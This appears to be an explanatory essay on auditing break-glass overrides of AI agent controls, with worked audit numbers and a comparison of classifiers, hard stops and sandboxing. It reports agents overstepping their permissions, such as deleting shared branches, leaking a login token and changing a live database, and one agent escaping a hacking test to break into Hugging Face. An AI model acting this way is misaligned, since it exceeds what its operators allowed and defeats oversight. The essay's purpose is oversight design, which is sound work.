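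A falling override rate is easy to mistake for success. The rate can also fall because people have found an unlogged route, such as running the agent's command themselves or using an account without the control. Detecting this requires a second record that doesn't depend on the override system. For example, if a company's servers record 1,000 permission changes in a week and the approval and override logs account for 970, someone has to explain the other 30.

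The override rate can also change when nobody's behavior has. Suppose 10,000 actions meet a control and people override 200 of them, a rate of 2%. If a new rule exempts 5,000 harmless actions, the same 200 overrides become a rate of 4%. Managers therefore need to see the count alongside the rate. They should also expect the count to vary by chance. If overrides happen independently, a weekly count of 200 will often move by about 14, and an agent that keeps retrying can cause much bigger swings.

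IMDA uses "human override rate" differently, to mean how often people reject or change what an agent proposes. A low rate may mean that people are approving proposals without thinking. IMDA also recommends tracking how quickly people respond and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Both checks would be useful for break-glass overrides. Someone who approves a complicated database change in two seconds probably hasn't reviewed it, whatever reason is in the log.

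### An example week

Suppose a company runs agents that maintain its online shop. In one week, 10,000 of their actions trigger a control, and people override it in 2% of cases. If each of those 200 overrides takes ten minutes to audit, the work takes about 33 hours, which is most of one person's working week.

The auditor finds that 120 of the 200 overrides, or 60%, have the same legitimate reason. A server's disk is nearly full, an alert is open, and the agent needs to delete old temporary files. The company changes the rule so that agents can delete temporary files more than 30 days old from one folder while such an alert is open. That leaves 80 overrides and about 13 hours of audits. The override rate falls to 0.8%, which in this case is an improvement because the rule now allows these legitimate deletions.

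A company might also change the rule too readily because doing so saves 20 hours. Even if the auditor checks all 120 overrides from one week and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of harmful ones could plausibly be as high as 2.5%, or three a week. This is the usual statistical limit at 95% confidence, and it assumes that the cases are independent and the auditor recognizes harm. After four weeks and 480 clean overrides, the limit is about 0.6%, or less than one a week.

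After changing the rule, the company should keep checking a random 10% of the 120 weekly deletions. Checking those 12 would take two hours, bringing the weekly total from 13 hours to about 15. Somebody will then still notice if agents start deleting the wrong files.

### When widening the rule would be a mistake

The same 120 overrides could lead the company to a bad decision in several ways. It might write the new rule too broadly, for example by letting agents delete any file on a server with a disk alert. Suppose people also refused 40 requests that week to delete other files, including backups and customers' photos. The broad rule would allow those deletions too, even though the 120 good overrides provide no evidence about them.

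The cause might also be a fault in one agent. If 110 of the 120 overrides came from one agent, and that agent's own error reports were filling the disk, the company should fix the agent, which would remove the 110 overrides without giving any agent a new power. Reviewers would miss this if their report ranked the reasons for overrides but didn't count overrides by agent.

An audit can be valuable even when nearly every override is legitimate. Suppose that about once a week an agent deletes a file that the accounting team needs, and the auditor notices in time to restore it from a backup. If nobody noticed, recreating the file would take 30 hours. Widening the rule would save 20 hours a week but add 30 hours of work recreating files.

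Software that widens rules automatically would be prone to all of these mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that a system could learn from its users and, for example, stop asking someone who always approves web searches. That is reasonable for searches but would be dangerous for deletions, because people also approve requests without reading them, and the system would then permanently allow actions that nobody had considered.

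A company's existing logs may not be enough to test a new control before adopting it. Zhao and colleagues found that logs work well for judging a stricter control that stops the agent, since the log contains everything up to the stop. A looser control lets the agent continue where it previously couldn't, and the log doesn't contain what would have happened next. The same problem arises when a control refuses an action and lets the agent try something else. In their experiments, a log of 7,200 agent runs wasn't enough to decide whether to adopt either of two controls of this kind. Rerunning only the blocked cases from saved copies of the system was enough to decide on both, with half as many agent calls as a live test would have needed.

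For the online shop, this would mean copying a server at the moment a deletion is refused, applying the new rule to the copy and watching what the agent does. This takes more work than reading the log and requires the company to have saved the right copies. The agent in the test also hasn't been told about the new rule, and it may behave differently once the rule appears in its instructions.

### Fewer checks, more hard stops or stronger containment?

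Some developers would rather reduce the number of checks that reach a person than improve the overrides. Anthropic argues for classifiers as a middle ground between manual review and no safeguards. Its internal incident log includes agents deleting shared code branches after misreading an instruction, uploading an engineer's login token and trying to change a live database, which it attributes to agents taking too much initiative. A classifier that compares the action with the user's request is well suited to catching such mistakes. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who had run 2,425 sessions since December, mostly in auto mode, and whose work no longer stalled while waiting for permission to open folders. This is a customer testimonial on the vendor's website, but the benefit is plausible.

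The strongest argument for classifiers is the staff time they save. Having a person approve each of the 10,000 actions in the example, at one minute each, would take 167 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that US officials disagreed about human involvement at a conference in October 2026. Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection said a human always has to be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department questioned whether agencies could keep a person involved at every step after staff cutbacks, and preferred narrow privileges with continuous monitoring.

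However, overrides are still needed with a better classifier, because it will sometimes block an action that somebody urgently needs. As these blocks become rarer, people will have less practice in dealing with them.

Others would use many more hard stops. The joint guidance advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In August 2026, after an incident involving an agent, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice and recommended that a person review, approve and monitor what agents do. If agents never touch production systems, most questions about overriding their controls disappear. Restricting agents this way is a good starting point for an organization with little experience of them. But people who find the agent useful may bypass the hard stop, for example by copying its commands into their own terminal, where the log attributes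 the work to a person.

The third alternative is to contain agents so well that an override can't do much damage. An agent with full permissions inside a sandbox that holds only copies is less dangerous than a restricted one on a live server. The FedScoop opinion piece *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys* proposes matching controls to what an agent can reach and change, with independent testing and strong isolation before the agent gets access to production. At OpenAI, Codex already works inside a sandbox and rarely needs to leave it.

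An agent can also escape containment without anyone choosing to override a control. FedScoop reports that in July 2026 an agent escaped from a test of its hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It took about 17,600 actions over several days and kept finding new ways in as defenders closed the old ones. Many of its attempts failed, but it was able to keep trying. Short-lived passwords and better isolation might have stopped it, but a rule about who may approve an override would not have.

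A sensible company would keep most of an agent's work in a sandbox, use a classifier to screen much of what has to leave it, and block the few actions that no agent should take. Overrides would then be for legitimate actions that affect real systems and can't wait. There should be few enough for a person to read every one. If there are too many, the company should first check whether its rules fit the work.
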